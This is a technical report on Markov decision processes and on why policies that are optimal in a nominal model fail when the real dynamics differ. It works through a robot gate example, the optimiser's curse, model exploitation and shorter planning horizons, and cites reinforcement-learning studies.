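# Why optimal policies for Markov decision processes fail when the world differs from the model

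## Markov decision processes and the ways a model can be wrong

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a sequence of decisions whose results depend partly on chance. Its solution is a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that does best on average if the model is correct. Operations researchers developed MDPs in the late 1940s and the 1950s, often to manage inventories. Economists, ecologists, health researchers and telecommunications engineers have since adopted them. MDPs are also the standard framework for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The name, after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov, refers to the assumption that the present state contains everything about the past that matters for the future.

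A policy computed from a Markov decision process is guaranteed to be optimal only if the model is correct. Planners get the model's probabilities from limited data or guesswork, and the world can change after they finish planning, so a policy that is optimal in the model may perform poorly in use.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

An MDP has a set of states (the situations that can arise) and a set of actions. For each state s and action a, the transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the next state is s′, and the reward r(s, a) is the immediate gain. Some formulations minimise costs instead of maximising rewards, but the theory is otherwise the same. Usually a discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, makes a reward t steps away worth γ^t times as much as the same reward now.

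A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, starts from the widest class of policies, whose choices may depend on the entire history of states and actions and may be random. The return of a policy is the discounted sum of the rewards it produces. The policy's value in state s, V(s), is the expected return from s onwards, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return.

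### Two routes and a gate

A robot has to get from a start to a goal by one of two routes. The short route takes 4 moves and passes three stops, S1, S2 and S3. Its third move, from S2 to S3, goes through a gate. The long route takes 6 moves and passes five stops, L1 to L5. The robot picks a route at the start, and at every stop it can go forward or back. Each move has a cost of 1. An attempt ends at the goal or after 100 moves. This cap keeps the total cost finite, so the example needs no discounting.

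Planning uses a single model, called the nominal model. In this example's nominal model, the gate is open and every move succeeds. The short route costs 4 and the long route costs 6, so the optimal policy takes the short route.

(Strictly, a cap on moves makes the number of moves already spent part of the state. Here it makes no difference, because heading for the goal by the shortest way is best however many moves remain.)

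### How value iteration finds the policy

Nine of the ten states offer two actions each, which makes 2⁹ = 512 policies that fix one action per state. A computer could try them all. The count grows exponentially with the number of states, though, so practical methods work with values instead. The optimal values V* satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

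V*(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ]

The sum runs over all next states s′. A state's value is the value of its best action, and an action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. With costs instead of rewards, "min" replaces "max". There is one equation per state, and each contains the unknown values of other states, so the equations can't be solved one at a time.

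Value iteration gets round this by guessing. It starts with any values at all, say zero everywhere, puts them into the right-hand side and takes what comes out as the next guess. Here are the successive guesses of the cost to reach the goal in the example, for five of the states:

| Sweep | Start | S1 | S2 (before the gate) | S3 (after the gate) | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
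| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Correct values spread backwards from the goal, one move per sweep, and nothing changes after the fifth sweep. In each state, the policy takes the action that achieves the minimum. At the start, the short route gives 1 + 3 = 4 and the long route gives 1 + 5 = 6, so the policy takes the short route.

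With discounting, the method works in every finite MDP, even when the outcomes of moves are uncertain. Each sweep multiplies the old guess by γ before using it, so the largest error shrinks by at least that factor. Reducing the error to a hundredth of its initial size is guaranteed after 44 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99.

### Why one fixed action per state is enough

Suppose the robot chooses its route at random, taking the short one with probability x. Its expected cost is 4x + 6(1 − x) = 6 − 2x, which is lowest at x = 1. In every state of every finite MDP, a random choice is likewise no better than the best single action, because its expected cost is a weighted average of the actions' expected costs.

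Memory does not help either. To prove this, Grand-Clément considers following any policy, including one that uses memory, for one step from state s and then receiving the optimal value of the state reached. By the Bellman equation, the total is at most V*(s). The same bound holds for any larger number of steps, and as that number grows, discounting shrinks the contribution of the final value towards zero. The policy's own return is therefore at most V*(s) too. So a finite discounted MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic (it never randomises) and stationary (it depends only on the current state). Such policies are also the easiest to carry out and to defend. Grand-Clément mentions medical treatment, where a doctor would struggle to explain why a therapy was chosen at random.

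There may be more than one optimal policy. At L1 the robot can go on or turn back and take the short route, and either way it needs 5 more moves. A policy can also be optimal from the start but not from other states. For example, a policy that takes the short route but would turn back at L3 still takes only 4 moves, because the robot never gets to L3. Grand-Clément calls a policy "uniformly optimal" only if it is best from every state. The difference is harmless if the model is correct, but not if the world can put the robot somewhere that the model ruled out.

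The argument assumes one known set of transition probabilities. *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2015) treats it as a standard result that a deterministic optimal strategy exists, but notes that randomisation becomes important when the transition probabilities are uncertain.

### Visit frequency and effective horizon

There is a second way to write the return of a policy, and it is handy for tracing the damage from a model error. The visit frequency of a state and action is the sum, over all time steps t, of γ^t times the probability that the policy is in that state and takes that action at step t. It counts how often the policy uses the pair, with later uses counting for less. The return is then

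Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a),

where μ stands for the visit frequency and the sum runs over all states and actions. In the two-route example, without discounting, the optimal policy has visit frequency 1 on each of the four moves of the short route and 0 on everything else. If the model is wrong about the far end of the long route, the cost of this policy stays at 4. (Such an error can still conceal a better route, of course.) If it is wrong about the gate, the error hits a move that every attempt makes.

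The visit frequencies of a discounted problem add up to 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon. This is roughly the number of steps that matter, which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Grand-Clément points to an interpretation from the 1950s in which 1 − γ is the chance, after each step, that the process stops and yields no further reward. The average number of steps before it stops is then 1/(1 − γ). If the example had used γ = 0.99 instead of a cap, its effective horizon would also have been 100 moves.

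A long horizon magnifies small errors. If value iteration stops while its values are still off by up to ε, the resulting policy can fall short of the best by up to 2εγ/(1 − γ), even with a perfect model. At γ = 0.99, that is 198ε.

### Chance inside the model and error about the model

An MDP can include any amount of randomness. Suppose the gate sticks, and each push gets the robot through with probability q, independently of earlier pushes. The robot needs 1/q pushes on average, so the short route takes 3 + 1/q moves on average (the cap on moves hardly matters unless q is tiny). That is 5 moves at q = 1/2, where the short route is still better, and 7 at q = 1/4, where the long route is better. The two routes tie at q = 1/3.

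A planner who puts the right q into the model gets the right policy in each case, but some attempts will still go badly. With q = 1/2, one attempt in eight takes four or more pushes and turns out worse than the long route. The model and the policy are still correct when this happens, because the calculation already weighted those attempts by their probability.

The situation is different if the model has q = 1 and the true value is 1/4. The expectation in the Bellman equation averages over next states in one model, not over models, so the optimal policy makes no allowance for the possibility that q is wrong. *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (2024) defines a "subjective" MDP as the true process, with its transition function Q, together with a separate family of transition functions that make up the agent's model. States evolve according to Q whatever the family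 contains.

### Five ways to be wrong

**A wrong probability.** The model has q = 1, but the true value is 1/2. The planner expects a cost of 4 and gets 5, but the policy is still optimal because the long route costs 6. The policy is wrong only when the true q is below 1/3. Such errors are routine. Grand-Clément motivates robust planning with a planner who has a finite record of past transitions and treats the observed averages as the true probabilities. The alternative is to keep a set of plausible probabilities, called an uncertainty set. *First-order sensitivity of the optimal value in a Markov decision model* (2019) makes the same observation about practice in general. It was motivated by freight transport, where planners estimate the probabilities from historical route data.

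How much an error changes the policy is a poor guide to how much it reduces performance. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, a robot chooses between two actions that lead to a good state with probabilities p and 1 − p, so the best action switches at p = 1/2. If p is estimated at 0.51 when it is really 0.49, the robot chooses the wrong action, but its probability of reaching the good state falls only from 0.51 to 0.49.

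**A blocked transition.** Someone locks the gate after the planner has finished, and a move that had probability 1 now has probability 0. This can be treated as the extreme case of a wrong probability, but it deserves separate treatment because 3 + 1/q grows without limit as q approaches 0, and because the usual ways of building a model often miss it. *First-order sensitivity of the optimal value in a Markov decision model* notes that modellers often leave out events of small probability. Data may not reveal the omission. If the gate is shut on 5% of days, independently each day, a modeller who visits once a day for 20 days has a 36% chance of finding it open every time.

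**The dynamics can drift.** The hinge rusts, and q falls from 1 in spring to 1/4 by autumn. The model was right when the planner wrote it, and the policy was optimal for a while. More of the same data may not help much, since an average over the whole year mixes crossings from before and after the rust. Grand-Clément also distinguishes probabilities that are unknown but fixed from those that vary over time.

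**A model can omit a state variable.** Suppose the gate is shut all day on half of all days, and the planner models this as q = 1/2. The model is right about the first push of the day but wrong about every later one. After a failed push, it still gives the next one an even chance, although the gate will stay shut for the rest of the day. No other value of q fixes this. The state has to include whether the gate is shut today, and if the robot cannot observe that, the problem becomes a partially observable MDP. The definitions in *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* allow such cases, in which the true transition function belongs to a different family of distributions from anything in the agent's model.

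**A wrong reward.** The planner forgot that the gate charges a toll of 3. Every move goes as predicted, but the short route actually costs 7. Grand-Clément finds uncertain rewards somewhat easier to handle than uncertain transitions. This is because changing a reward doesn't affect the visit frequencies, so the return changes in proportion to the reward change, but changing a transition probability affects where the robot goes next and therefore the visit frequencies of all later states.

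The rest of this report deals mainly with wrong probabilities, blocked transitions and drifting dynamics. In each case the planner has the right states, actions and rewards, and only P is wrong, so one can compare the nominal model with the true dynamics transition by transition.

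## What an optimal policy does when its route is blocked

Suppose the planner computes the optimal policy for the two-route example with the gate open, and someone then locks the gate. The robot moves from the start to S1 and then to S2. On its third move it pushes the gate, which stays shut, so the robot is still at S2. The policy depends only on the current state, and its action at S2 is to go forward, so the robot keeps pushing. It pushes 98 times in all and reaches the limit of 100 moves, although the long route was open the whole time.

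The optimal policy costs 4 when the gate is open, which is 2 less than the long route, but 100 when the gate is locked, which is 94 more than the long route.

### How likely a blockage has to be

Let b be the probability that the gate is locked for a whole attempt. If the policy stays fixed, the expected cost of the short route is

4(1 − b) + 100b = 4 + 96b.

The long route always costs 6, so the two are equal when 96b = 2, or b = 1/48 (about 2.1%). If a blockage is more likely than that, a robot that always takes the long route does better on average.

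A probability this small is hard to detect. A gate that is shut on 5% of days gives the short route an expected cost of 8.8, but as the previous section showed, a modeller who visits on 20 days has a 36% chance of never finding it shut. At the break-even rate of 1 day in 48, a modeller who visits on 142 days still has a 5% chance of never finding it shut.

The break-even chance of a blockage depends heavily on how long the robot may stay stuck. With a limit of N moves, it is 2/(N − 4), which is 12.5% for N = 20 and 0.2% for N = 1,000. With no limit and no discounting, any chance of a permanent blockage makes the expected number of moves infinite. Discounting has much the same effect as a limit. At γ = 0.99, pushing forever counts as 100 discounted moves, the effective horizon, while the two routes count as 3.94 and 5.85, so the break-even chance is 2.0%.

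All of this assumes that the robot can't change its policy on the way. (If it turned back after the first failed push, it would need only 11 moves in total.)

### Repeating a useless action

Pushing a gate again after a failed push is sometimes right. If each push works with probability 1/2, independently of the others, a robot at S2 needs 3 more moves on average to reach the goal through the gate, and 8 to go back and around it. It should therefore keep pushing, however many pushes have failed. If the gate is locked, pushing achieves nothing, but the policy has only one action for S2, so the robot keeps pushing in both cases.

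In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) ran a test very close to this example. They used Dyna-Q, a method that learns from both real moves and moves simulated in a learned model, to train a program to cross grids of 6 by 6 or 7 by 7 cells. Then they put obstacles across the learned path in one grid and kept a gate closed until the third time step in another. Without further training, the program followed its old path in both grids and collided with the obstacles and the closed gate.

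Jin and colleagues also tried a simple safety shield, which replaces any action that would cause a collision with "stop". At the new obstacles, the program stopped indefinitely. At the gate, it waited, went through as soon as the gate opened, and reached the goal in the shortest possible time. Jin and colleagues attribute this success to the timing. If the gate had stayed shut until step 7 or later, a detour would have been better, but the shielded program would still have waited.

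Retraining in the changed grid gave the best path round the obstacles. In the gate grid, retraining gave a path of 13 steps, 4 more than the path from a method that rechecked the gate during the run. The grids are tiny, and Jin and colleagues chose changes that would affect the learned path, so the test shows that the failure can happen but doesn't measure how common it is.

### Landing off the planned route

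A locked gate leaves the robot in a state that the plan already passes through, but other changes put it in a state the plan never reaches. Suppose the floor at the start becomes slippery and the first move takes the robot to L1 instead of S1. The outcome then depends on actions that had no effect on the policy's cost in the nominal model.

With the policy from the previous section that turns back at L3, the robot goes from L1 to L2 and L3, then moves back and forth between L2 and L3 until it runs out of moves, for a cost of 100. A policy that is also best from L1 onwards gets the robot to the goal in 6 moves, counting the slip. Both policies cost exactly 4 in the nominal model, so comparing their nominal costs doesn't show the planner which is better.

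The difference between an optimal policy and a uniformly optimal one begins to matter here. Grand-Clément notes that the two coincide if every state has a positive probability of being the starting state, but otherwise uniform optimality is a much stronger requirement. He compares it with subgame-perfect equilibrium in game theory, where players' strategies must be best even in parts of the game they never reach.

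Solving the whole model usually produces a uniformly optimal policy with no extra work, and most standard algorithms, including value iteration, return one. In the example, value iteration computed the cost from L1 even though the optimal policy never takes the robot there.

A program that learns by trial and error has no such assurance, because it may never visit some of the states that matter later. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested this by altering Atari video games, mostly to make them easier. In the table-tennis game Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the height of the ball, and earlier work had found that trained programs used the paddle to locate the ball. Blüml and colleagues therefore made a version in which the opponent stands still while the ball flies towards the program's side. This should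 make the game easier, but the paddle no longer indicates where the ball is.

Across 17 games and about 30 variations, every learning method lost performance, though not equally. SCoBots, which work with objects on the screen instead of raw pixels, lost about 20% overall. IMPALA, which uses a more elaborate neural network, stayed above the level of expert humans on average. In Pong, following the ball and following the opponent's paddle had worked equally well during training, much like the two policies that differ only at L3.

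*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) describes a driving test in which a program had to extrapolate. Obstacles appeared only in the ditches during training, but could appear on the road afterwards. Neural networks learned to predict rewards from the training cases, and a planner used their predictions in the new setting. Driving fast on the road had earned high rewards in training, which gave no direct evidence about hitting anything there. Policies optimized for the average prediction almost always drove at full speed, while those optimized for the less favourable predictions drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles. The error in this test was in the rewards, not the transitions, but it arose from the same lack of experience.

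### A change that the state does not show

Uniform optimality helps after the slip because L1 is a state in the model, and the actions there still do what the model predicts. It doesn't help at the locked gate, because the policy that pushes 98 times is already uniformly optimal in the nominal model. Value iteration found the best action for every state on the assumption that the gate is open.

The lock is a state variable missing from the model, like the gate in the previous section that stayed shut for whole days. At S2, the robot needs one action if the gate is open and another if it is locked, but the model has one state for both. Solving the nominal model more accurately, or from more starting points, can't add the missing half of the states.

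Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, formalized this observation as an epistemic POMDP, a partially observable MDP that arises from the planner's lack of knowledge. At the start of each attempt, one MDP is drawn at random from those the evidence leaves possible, and it stays fixed until the attempt ends. The robot observes its state, but not which MDP it is in. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, if the probabilities of the MDPs are right, a policy's expected return in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected return in use. In the gate example, the gate is open in one MDP, which has probability 1 − b, and locked in the other, which has probability b. The short route's expected cost in the epistemic POMDP is again 4 + 96b.

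In the combined problem, memory can help. A failed push is evidence that the gate is locked, but a policy that depends only on the current state can't use that evidence later. The previous section's proof that memory is useless still holds for each MDP separately, but not for a robot that may be in either one.

Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated the effect with pictures of clothing. A program had to guess the type of garment in a picture until it was right, losing 1 point for each wrong guess. They trained it with DQN (deep Q-network), a method in which a neural network estimates the value of each action. On a new picture, the program either got the answer on its first guess or kept repeating the same wrong answer, because a wrong guess does not change the picture and so does not change the state.

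Two small modifications did better on new pictures, with no difference in training performance. One guessed at random after the first error, and the other worked through the answers in order of confidence. Ghosh and colleagues argue that any method that treats such a task as an MDP will repeat itself, because the optimal policy is deterministic. (Strictly, an MDP can have random optimal policies too, but only where several actions tie for best.)

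If the hidden change makes an old action dangerous, the agent crashes. Maeda, Watahiki and colleagues (2019), in *Reconnaissance and Planning algorithm for constrained MDP*, trained simulated cars to drive round a circuit and then narrowed the track. The cars earned points for distance travelled, at 1,250 a lap, and lost 200 for each collision. They compared DQN with two methods that check for danger separately. Their own method, RP, learns to estimate the risk of collision and then allows only actions with a low enough risk. Model predictive control simulates a few steps ahead before every move and picks the most rewarding action that looks safe.

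| Method | Reward, original track | Crash probability | Reward, narrowed track | Crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 1432 | 0.05 | −151 | 1.00 |
| DQN with extra crash penalty | 933 | 0.40 | −145 | 0.99 |
| RP | 1439 | 0 | 377 | 0 |
| Model predictive control, 4 steps | 1055 | 0.35 | 959 | 0.55 |

DQN and RP performed almost equally well on the original track, but DQN crashed in every run on the narrowed one. An extra penalty for crashes during training made almost no difference, presumably because the policy learned to avoid only the old walls. RP avoided crashing but kept only about a quarter of its reward. Model predictive control kept most of its reward but crashed in more than half of its runs. It also took 36.5 seconds of computing per run, compared with about 1 second for the others.

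The comparison favours the methods that check for danger, because they had information about the new track. Maeda and colleagues describe the state as the car's location, velocity and direction, and they attribute DQN's crashes to its lack of information about where the walls had moved. RP treats a wall as a row of fixed points, so it can estimate the risk on a track of any shape. The experiment therefore shows how much it helps to take the change into account when choosing an action, but not that RP would do better than DQN if both had the same information.

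Training on a wide range of obstacles solves only part of the problem. *Beyond Specialization* (2026) tested robot navigation policies that choose each move from a laser scan and a few other numbers, without memory. The policy trained on the most varied set of maps had the highest average success rate, but it still ran out of time in 19.1% of mazes. It had learned to avoid collisions, but could not keep to a long detour when the direct way was blocked. A single scan does not show which corridors the robot has already tried, so this difficulty remains even when training includes mazes. Giving the policy directions from a path planner helped most.

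### Reaching the goal at a much higher cost

A policy can also be a poor choice even when it gets the robot to its goal. If the gate sticks and each push works with probability 1/20, the short route takes about 23 moves on average, while the long route takes 6. The robot still nearly always arrives within the limit, so a planner who only counts successes would see almost nothing wrong.

Heinonen, Biferale and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows*, measured this kind of loss in a simulated insect that looks for the source of a smell. Turbulent air breaks the smell into rare whiffs. The insect can't observe where the source is, so it assigns a probability to every possible position and updates these after each step, using a model of how the wind spreads the smell. Heinonen and colleagues computed a near-optimal policy with an algorithm called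 Perseus and compared it with four simpler rules:

- Infotaxis makes the move that promises the most information about the source's position.
- Space-aware infotaxis also takes the distance to the source into account.
- Thompson sampling picks a possible position at random, according to the current probabilities, and heads towards it for a while.
- QMDP makes the move that would be best on average if the position were about to become known.

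They then changed the turbulence of the air without changing the insect's model. To increase turbulence, they doubled the strength of the mixing and halved the wind speed, and to decrease it, they did the reverse. The table gives the average number of steps beyond the 49 that a direct path would take.

| Policy | Correct model | More turbulence | Less turbulence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal (Perseus) | 39.1 | 349.1 | 91.2 |
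| Space-aware infotaxis | 43.8 | 179.4 | 79.6 |
| Infotaxis | 75.5 | 174.5 | 120.1 |
| Thompson sampling | 77.0 | 262.1 | 105.2 |
| QMDP | 97.9 | 1852.1 | 231.4 |

The near-optimal policy was the best of the five with a correct model and the second worst in more turbulence. All five used the same wrong model to update their probabilities, so the differences come from how they chose their moves. The averages also make the near-optimal policy look better than it was, because Heinonen and colleagues leave out searches that fail to find the source within 10,000 steps. In more turbulence, 2.6% of the near-optimal policy's searches failed this way, while none did with space-aware infotaxis.

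The trade-off is similar to the one at the gate. With a correct model, the near-optimal policy beats space-aware infotaxis by 4.7 steps, but in more turbulence it loses by 169.7 steps. If those were the only two possibilities, space-aware infotaxis would be better on average if the chance of more turbulence exceeded 2.7%. Counting the failed searches would lower that threshold.

QMDP was the worst of the five with a correct model and by far the worst with a wrong one, so a worse policy isn't necessarily a safer one.

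### When an optimal policy survives a change

As the visit frequencies in the previous section showed, a change to moves that the policy never makes leaves its cost as it was.

If the change does affect the policy's own route, whether the policy stays optimal depends on how much shorter that route was than the alternatives. The short route is 2 moves shorter than the other, so it remains the best choice as long as the change adds fewer than 2 moves on average and does not shorten the other route. For the sticking gate, the two routes tie at q = 1/3.

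The policy can also work if the change shows up in the state and the model implies the right action there. After the slip to L1, a uniformly optimal policy loses 2 moves.

The direction of an error can matter as much as its size. Heinonen and colleagues doubled and halved the mixing and the wind. The near-optimal policy lost 310 steps when the air was more turbulent than in its model. When the air was less turbulent, it lost only 52 and still came second. The researchers suggest that a planner who doesn't know the conditions may do better to assume more turbulence.

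## Why optimising a wrong model makes its errors costlier

With the gate locked, a robot that chose its route by tossing a coin would have an average cost of 53. The optimal policy has a cost of 100 because a robot following it goes to the gate every time, rather than half the time.

The planner chose the short route because the model wrongly treated the gate as open, which made that route look better than it was, so the failure was not just bad luck.

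### Safety margins that the model does not reward

In the Q-learning section of their reinforcement learning textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto describe a grid with the start in the bottom left corner, the goal in the bottom right corner, and a cliff in the ten cells between them. An ordinary move gives a reward of −1. Stepping off the cliff gives −100 and puts the robot back at the start. The best path takes 13 moves: one up, 11 along the edge, and one down to the goal. A path one row further from the cliff takes 15.

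In this model every move succeeds, so the robot can walk right beside the cliff without danger. Distance from the cliff therefore has no value, and the optimal policy follows the edge to save 2 moves, as it would to save even a hundredth of a move.

Now suppose the floor is slippery. Whenever the robot tries to leave a cell in one of the ten columns above the cliff, it has a 5% chance of sliding one cell down instead. On the edge path, the robot gets past all ten cells with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%. On the higher path, it has to slip twice to fall. In the table, a robot on the higher path climbs back up after a slip, and the average costs include falls and restarts.

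| Path | Cost without slips | Chance of passing the cliff without a fall | Average cost with slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the edge | 13 | 60% | 84 |
| One row higher | 15 | 97% | 19 |

The two paths break even at a slip chance of only about 0.2% per move.

Under the nominal model, a robot on the edge also gains nothing by climbing back up, because the best route to the goal from there is along the edge. A robot that starts on the higher row but follows the edge after its first slip falls about 10% of the time, compared with 2.6% for one that climbs back.

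In Sutton and Barto's own experiment, the slips come from the learning program, which makes some moves at random to explore. One learning method, Q-learning, values each action as if the robot will act optimally from then on, so the robot learns the edge path and occasionally falls off. The other, Sarsa, takes the random moves into account, so the robot learns the longer path and earns more reward during training. If the random moves gradually stop, both methods end up on the edge path, which is optimal once there are no random moves.

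### The optimiser's curse

The slippery floor is a single error that affects one path more than the other. Estimation errors affect every option, making some look better than they are and others worse. They average out for an option picked in advance, but not for the option with the best estimate.

Suppose there are ten routes, each with a true cost of 6. The planner's estimates are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The planner picks the route with the lowest estimate, which is about 4.5 on average, but the route's true cost is still 6. Picking the lowest estimate causes this underestimate, which grows with the number of routes. For 100 routes, the lowest estimate is about 3.5 on average.

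*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. Its simplest example, quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, has three options, each with a true value of zero and the same kind of estimation error. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a decision maker who picks that option should expect its true value to fall short of the estimate by 0.85 on average.

If all the routes actually cost the same, the planner is disappointed but loses nothing by the choice. The planner can lose when a better option is available, even one whose cost is well known. If an eleventh route is certain to cost 5, a planner who compares it with just one of the estimated routes chooses wrongly 16% of the time. Comparing it with all ten raises that to 82%, although the individual estimates are no worse than before.

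The curse also makes planners favour the options they know least about. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 in nine of the ten estimates and 2 in the tenth, the tenth route has the lowest estimate about 44% of the time. In an MDP, the worst estimates are usually for the actions that occur least often in the data.

An MDP also repeats the choice in every state. The Bellman equation passes the highest estimate back to earlier states, along with any error in it. Sutton and Barto show this with a robot that can go right, for a reward of 0, or left, to a state with many actions whose rewards average −0.1. Going left is worse, but after a few tries at least one of those actions will probably look good, so Q-learning at first goes left much more often than right.

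Double learning is a remedy for overestimating the value of the chosen action. It keeps two sets of estimates, each learned from separate experience. The learner uses one set to choose an action and the other to estimate that action's value. An error that made the action look good in the first set doesn't tend to recur in the second, so the estimated value is right on average. A planner could likewise test a policy in a second model, built from data that was not used to choose the policy.

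(Estimated models can produce biased values even if nobody chooses anything, because values aren't proportional to transition probabilities. Suppose the sticking gate has q = 1/2, and the planner is equally likely to estimate 0.4 or 0.6. The estimate of q is right on average, but the estimated number of pushes averages 2.08 instead of 2. Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and variance approximation in value function estimates*, derived approximate formulas for such errors and tested them on the mailing records of a mail-order company.)

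Smith and Winkler recommend correcting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". Suppose the planner believes, before estimating anything, that the true costs of such routes vary around 6 with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates' errors have the same standard deviation, so the planner should move each estimate halfway towards 6, and an estimate of 4.5 becomes 5.25. With this correction, the planner makes the mistake of rejecting the route that costs 5 in only 21% of cases. The correction doesn't change the order of the ten estimated routes, because it moves every estimate the same proportion of the way towards 6. It can change their order only if some estimates are more reliable than others, or if the planner has different expectations for different routes.

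### Model exploitation

A planner who solves an MDP chooses from far more than ten options. The cliff grid has 37 cells where the robot chooses among four directions, which makes about 2 × 10²² deterministic policies. With so many policies, some probably have good estimates because of the model's mistakes, and optimisation tends to find them. Researchers call this model exploitation.

The problem can be severe when a program learns its model from data. *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports on nine versions of a program that learned to balance a pole by practising in its own model. In some versions, the policy earned high rewards in the model and almost none in the real task. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), researchers have mainly tried to prevent this by estimating how uncertain the model is.

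Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, gave a precise definition. Write J(π) for the expected return of policy π in the model and J′(π) for its expected return in the world. The model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J(π) > J(π′) and J′(π′) > J′(π).

Of the two policies, the one with the higher value in the model has the lower value in the world. This is true of the two routes if the gate is locked.

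Their main theorem states that any two non-trivial, non-equivalent transition models are exploitable on any policy set that contains an open subset. A model is trivial if every policy has the same return in it, and two models are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. Roughly, a policy set contains an open subset if it includes some randomised policy and every policy close enough to it, as the set of all stationary policies does.

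The proof compares the gradients of J, a policy's return in the model, and J′, its return in the world. A policy is a list of action probabilities, and its return changes smoothly as they change. The gradient of each return at a policy is the direction in which small changes to the probabilities raise that return fastest. If the two gradients point in different directions at some policy, some direction of change raises J and lowers J′. A small step in that direction gives a policy with a higher J and a lower J′ than a small step in the opposite direction.

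In the remaining case, the two gradients point the same way at every policy in the open set. Because the return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, this agreement extends to all stationary policies. Bhamidipaty and colleagues then show that J′ must rise whenever J rises. The two models therefore rank all policies the same way, which makes them equivalent, and the theorem excludes equivalent models.

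A planner with a wrong model can still choose well. Suppose each push at the gate works with probability 1/2, but the gate is open in the model. The short route is the best choice in both the model and the real world. Two other policies are worse. Policy A tosses a coin to choose between the routes. Policy B always takes the short route, but each time it reaches S1 it has a 1/4 chance of turning back to the start, which wastes two-thirds of a move on average.

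| Policy | Cost in the model | Cost in the world |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the short route | 4 | 5 |
| A | 5 | 5.5 |
| B | 4.67 | 5.67 |

B scores higher than A in the model, even though A does better in the world. This makes the model exploitable, but the planner chooses neither A nor B, so it loses nothing from the misranking.

The theorem sets no minimum size for the inversion and doesn't show that the optimal policy is one of the two inverted policies. Bhamidipaty and colleagues acknowledge that small, rare inversions are unlikely to matter much for safety, so they also define inversions in which both differences must exceed some ε, and derive a planning horizon short enough to rule these out.

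They also prove that inversions occur among policies whose return is within any fixed distance of the best, and among policies that are nearly deterministic. Restricting the search to these policies therefore doesn't make a model unexploitable. But the theorem doesn't apply to the fully deterministic policies that value iteration chooses from, because they form a finite set with no open subset.

Errors in transitions differ from errors in rewards when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues had proved a similar theorem about rewards in 2022, but they also showed that for almost any finite set of policies, there is a wrong reward function that never reverses the policies' true order and is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true one. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found no such guarantee for transitions.

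### Planning less far ahead

Planners often use a smaller discount factor than the problem specifies, to save computing time. With an accurate model, this can't improve the policy. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) showed that a smaller one often improves the policy if the model comes from limited data.

One experiment used 1,000 random MDPs with 10 states and 2 actions. Models of each MDP were estimated from 5, 10, 20 or 50 sequences of ten random moves. The optimal policy in each estimated model was then computed with various discount factors and scored in the true MDP with γ = 0.99. The best discount factor for planning rose with more data, but on average it was below 0.65 at every amount of data. A discount factor below 0.65 gives an effective horizon of less than 3 steps, compared with 100 steps in the true problem.

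Jiang and colleagues explain this as overfitting. Suppose the planner knows the rewards but not the transitions. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, so the same policy is optimal whatever the transitions are, barring ties. Raising γ never removes a policy from the set that could be optimal under some transitions, and usually adds many. For γ close to 1, the set contains at least 2⁸ = 256 of the 1,024 deterministic policies in an MDP of this size. A planner with a short horizon therefore chooses from fewer policies, so there are fewer wrong ones that an estimation error could make look optimal.

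They also prove a bound on the loss. Let H be the true effective horizon, h the one used for planning, R the largest reward, n the number of observations of each action in each state, and N the number of policies on the list. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

(H − h)R + 2h²R √( ln(2|S||A|N/δ) / 2n ),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The first term is the price of ignoring the distant future, and it shrinks as h grows. The second is the price of the estimation errors. It grows with the square of the horizon and shrinks as data accumulate, so more data favour a longer horizon.

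The bound correctly implies that more data justifies a longer horizon, but the horizons it gives are much too short to use. For an MDP with 10 states and 2 actions, with N = 1,024 and δ = 0.05, it gives an effective horizon of 10 only after about 11,000 observations of each action in each state. The experiments had at most 25. Jiang and colleagues instead suggest choosing the discount factor by cross-validation, computing policies with several discount factors from one part of the data and testing them in a model estimated from the rest. In their experiments, this did almost as well as the best fixed discount factor for each amount of data.

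Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, again found that intermediate discount factors did best. A similar pattern appears in much larger problems. *HaM-World* (2026) tests different planning horizons for a planner that tries out sequences of moves in a learned model. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four control tasks. At 20 steps, performance on three of them was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the planner's usual setting. Some of that drop may have come from the search itself, since the planner tried the same number of sequences at every length.

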